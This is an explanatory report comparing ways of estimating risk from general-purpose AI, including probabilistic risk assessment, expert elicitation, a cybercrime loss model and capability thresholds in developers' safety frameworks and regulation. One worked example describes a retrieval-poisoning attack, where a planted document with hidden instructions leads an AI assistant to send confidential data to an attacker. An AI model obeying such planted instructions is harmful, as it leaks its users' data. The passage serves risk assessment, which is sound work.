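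*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sets out a detailed procedure for assessing general-purpose AI without a fixed use. It adapts the approach nuclear engineers use when they combine event trees and fault trees. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

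Assessors look for hazards under four headings:

- **Capabilities**, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge**, such as biochemistry.
- **Affordances**, which include the model's access to the internet or other systems.
- **Impact domains**, the parts of society or nature that could suffer.

For each item, they imagine it at the highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider both mistakes and harmful things the model does well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the latter to cause the larger harms, although standard tests mostly check for mistakes.

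#### Steps and their likelihoods

The assessors then break each scenario into steps. In simplified form, the calculation is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in a collection that an AI assistant searches. When the assistant retrieves that document to answer an ordinary question, it follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker.

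Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone plants such a document within a year, a 1 in 5 chance that the assistant then retrieves it, and a 3 in 10 chance that the assistant then obeys it. The scenario's probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6% a year. The last estimate could come partly from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues would accept a 30% success rate in such a test as partial evidence, after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

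Assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels, covering a period they set in advance, rather than giving an exact final figure. The highest level is for odds between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1, and the lowest is for odds of less than 1 in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Team members first make independent estimates and then compare their reasoning. If they still disagree, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate to avoid understating the risk.

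#### Combinations of capabilities, knowledge and access

In more thorough versions of the assessment, assessors look for combined effects. They go through pairs of items in a table and ask whether the two together open a new path to harm, make an existing one worse, or change the kind of harm. If they find such an effect, they write a new scenario and estimate its severity and likelihood separately.

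This is a search for interaction hazards within a single model. A model that reasons well and knows computer security may be able to plan a workable attack, and privileged access to a network may let it carry out the plan. To find this hazard, assessors have to consider all three items together. A list of 30 items has 435 pairs but 4,060 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues do not ask assessors to check every group of three. For combinations larger than a pair, they rely on threats that experts already know or can imagine.

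#### A maximum in place of a total

A spreadsheet converts each scenario's severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, then produces a report card with the highest level in each group of items. The card's overall figure, the "total maximum risk level", is the highest level of any scenario. A separate table shows how many scenarios have each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the reasoning. The card also sorts the scenarios into six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single figure for the whole system would hide such differences.

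The maximum shows the worst scenario, but it can't replace a sum. Suppose one model has a single scenario with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a thousand people, and another has fifty such scenarios. Both get the same maximum, although the expected number of deaths is 1 for the first and 50 for the second. As with separate limits for each hazard, assessors can also lower the maximum just by splitting one scenario into several.

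A reader can use the table of counts to estimate the total probability of harm more closely. If twenty scenarios of the same severity each have a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, their probabilities add up to between 0.2% and 2%. The chance that at least one of them happens is therefore at most 2%, even if they overlap. But assessors only sample the possible hazards, so the true probability of harm that severe could be higher.

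The procedure still has no track record in practice. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the procedure, its spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests. They acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective and that another team might not reproduce them exactly.

### Estimates and tolerable risk

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (December 2025), Touzet and colleagues argue for full numerical estimates where possible. They want analysts to build the scenarios first, using fault trees, event trees, FMEA, STPA or a bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree for the causes of an event to an event tree for its consequences.

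The proposed method for estimating the probabilities is to question experts in a structured way and use Bayesian statistics to update their answers as evidence arrives. Random draws, as in the shuttle's uncertainty calculation, then show how errors in the inputs affect the result. Bayesian networks and copulas account for steps that depend on one another.

Touzet and colleagues criticise public attempts to estimate AI risk because most stop at capability tests. A test might show that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, but that score doesn't measure how many attacks would occur or how much damage they would do. They treat the score as one input to a risk model, which must also cover who would attack, which targets they would choose, and how the attack would lead to harm.

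Touzet and colleagues also describe how regulators could use the results. Developers would estimate the harm from a model, independent experts would audit the estimates, and a regulator would compare them with a tolerable level of risk that it had set in advance. They leave that level to policymakers, because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept.

It makes sense for a developer to set its risk tolerance before it estimates the risk, since otherwise it could choose a tolerance just above the estimate. Stelling and colleagues add that a developer without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders then struggle to examine that level or notice when it rises.

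Touzet and colleagues do not want to rely on probabilities alone. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five also use tests or requirements that do not depend on probability. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens.

They argue that some harms from AI are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that a developer would have to prove it is. They acknowledge that current models do not allow such proofs and call for research into designs that would. Until such designs exist, a rule requiring proof could keep dangerous models off the market, but it could not distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one, because neither would pass.

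### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to nine attack scenarios, which its researchers refined with four cybersecurity experts. For each scenario, they first estimate the risk when criminals use little or no AI, because cybercrime would exist without AI and only the additional harm is due to the AI model. They build this baseline as a Bayesian network, drawing on cyber threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.

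Next, they choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how much a model could help an attacker, and link them to the network's inputs. Nine experts estimated the effects in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds where participants can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's reasoning. Language models also produced estimates, all of which one expert checked for implausible values. The researchers then turn the estimates into probability distributions and draw from them at random to calculate a range of possible outcomes for each scenario.

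Experts need concrete questions to estimate risk. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. The experts then estimated the probability that attackers with such a model would complete a particular step of an attack.

An invented phishing scenario shows how the parts fit together:

| Input | Little or no AI | With AI |
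|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 60 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 5% | 10% |
| Average loss per successful attack | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Total loss per year | €20 million | €120 million |

AI adds €100 million a year to the losses. Suppose the experts' estimates of the number of attacks with AI and of their success rate each have an error factor of 2. If the two errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that the added loss lies between about €25 million and €300 million. If both estimates are off by the same factor in the same direction, the range widens to €10 million to €460 million.

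If a regulator set a tolerance of €150 million, the central estimate of €100 million would put the model within it, but if the errors are independent, the model would still have about a 28% chance of exceeding the tolerance.

Experts who have studied the same past attacks are likely to err in the same direction. Adding language models to the panel may not help, because different models often make the same mistakes. Their agreement could narrow the range without making it more accurate.

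Adding up the results for all nine scenarios would give a figure for those kinds of attack, but it would leave out other cybercrime and the dangerous medical advice that the same model might give.

### Capability thresholds in practice

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds rather than a limit on the overall probability of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer commits to act, for example by adding safeguards or pausing development. The twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, which companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, typically set such thresholds and tend to concentrate on a few categories of hazard, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

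Such thresholds do not limit the total harm across all categories. An overall limit would require a clearly stated risk tolerance, which the frameworks lack. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could become more dangerous without any company exceeding its own standard. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside the known categories.

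Stelling and colleagues judge the frameworks against a proposal that would link thresholds to a tolerance. A developer would first state the probability and severity of harm it accepts, then use a risk model to work out which safeguards each level of capability requires. In the phishing example, if the developer tolerated €50 million in added losses, the safeguards would have to prevent at least half of the €100 million. A weaker model that added only €30 million would need no further safeguards in this scenario, beyond any needed for a safety margin.

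Developers of general-purpose AI can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to model systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, and supply a framework to the AI Office. Under the July 2025 version, they define tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by capability, and judge whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. As with medical devices, the developer has to judge the overall risk, but the Code sets no numerical limit for it.

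California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Many commitments are hard to violate because they use phrases such as "may consider".

### Thresholds or a limit on total harm

A developer can check whether a model reaches a capability threshold before releasing it, without guessing how many criminals will use it. This matters most for harms that have never happened, because data on them would only become available after a disaster.

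But a threshold doesn't account for exposure. The same capability gets the same score whether a thousand people or a hundred million can use the model. A model could also stay just below every threshold and still cause a great deal of harm in total. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, a more skilful attacker may still succeed.

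A limit on total harm would count many moderate risks that each fall below a threshold. Numerical estimates also let a developer see which step of an attack to block first and let a regulator weigh the harm against a model's benefits. But the least certain scenario can dominate the total. Suppose a model's better-understood hazards would cause 100 deaths a year on average. In one further scenario, the model helps someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, and experts put its annual probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. This adds between 1 and 10,000 expected deaths a year, so the total lies between 101 and 10,100. Better data on the other hazards would hardly narrow that range.

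Critics object that numbers based on expert guesses are falsely precise. Touzet and colleagues partly share this concern and warn that people give too much weight to figures that look exact. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to avoid false precision by using broad likelihood levels. This helps, but errors still compound when assessors multiply the likelihoods of a scenario's steps, so even a single broad level for the whole scenario can overstate how much they know.

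Defenders of estimates can reply that a threshold described as "severe" also rests on a guess, and that readers can't compare such a threshold with later evidence. This is a good reason to publish estimates with their ranges. In the epidemic example, the range shows that this scenario deserves the most attention, but not that the model meets a limit of 1,000 deaths a year.

An incomplete sum can still show that a model exceeds a limit. If sound lower bounds for phishing and fraud add up to more than the limit, the missing scenarios can only raise the total. A sum below the limit proves much less, because one missing scenario could be larger than all the others. Numerical limits are therefore most useful for defined services and for common crimes with good records. For catastrophic misuse, capability thresholds are a more practical basis for decisions, provided developers explain what level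 of harm each threshold is meant to prevent.
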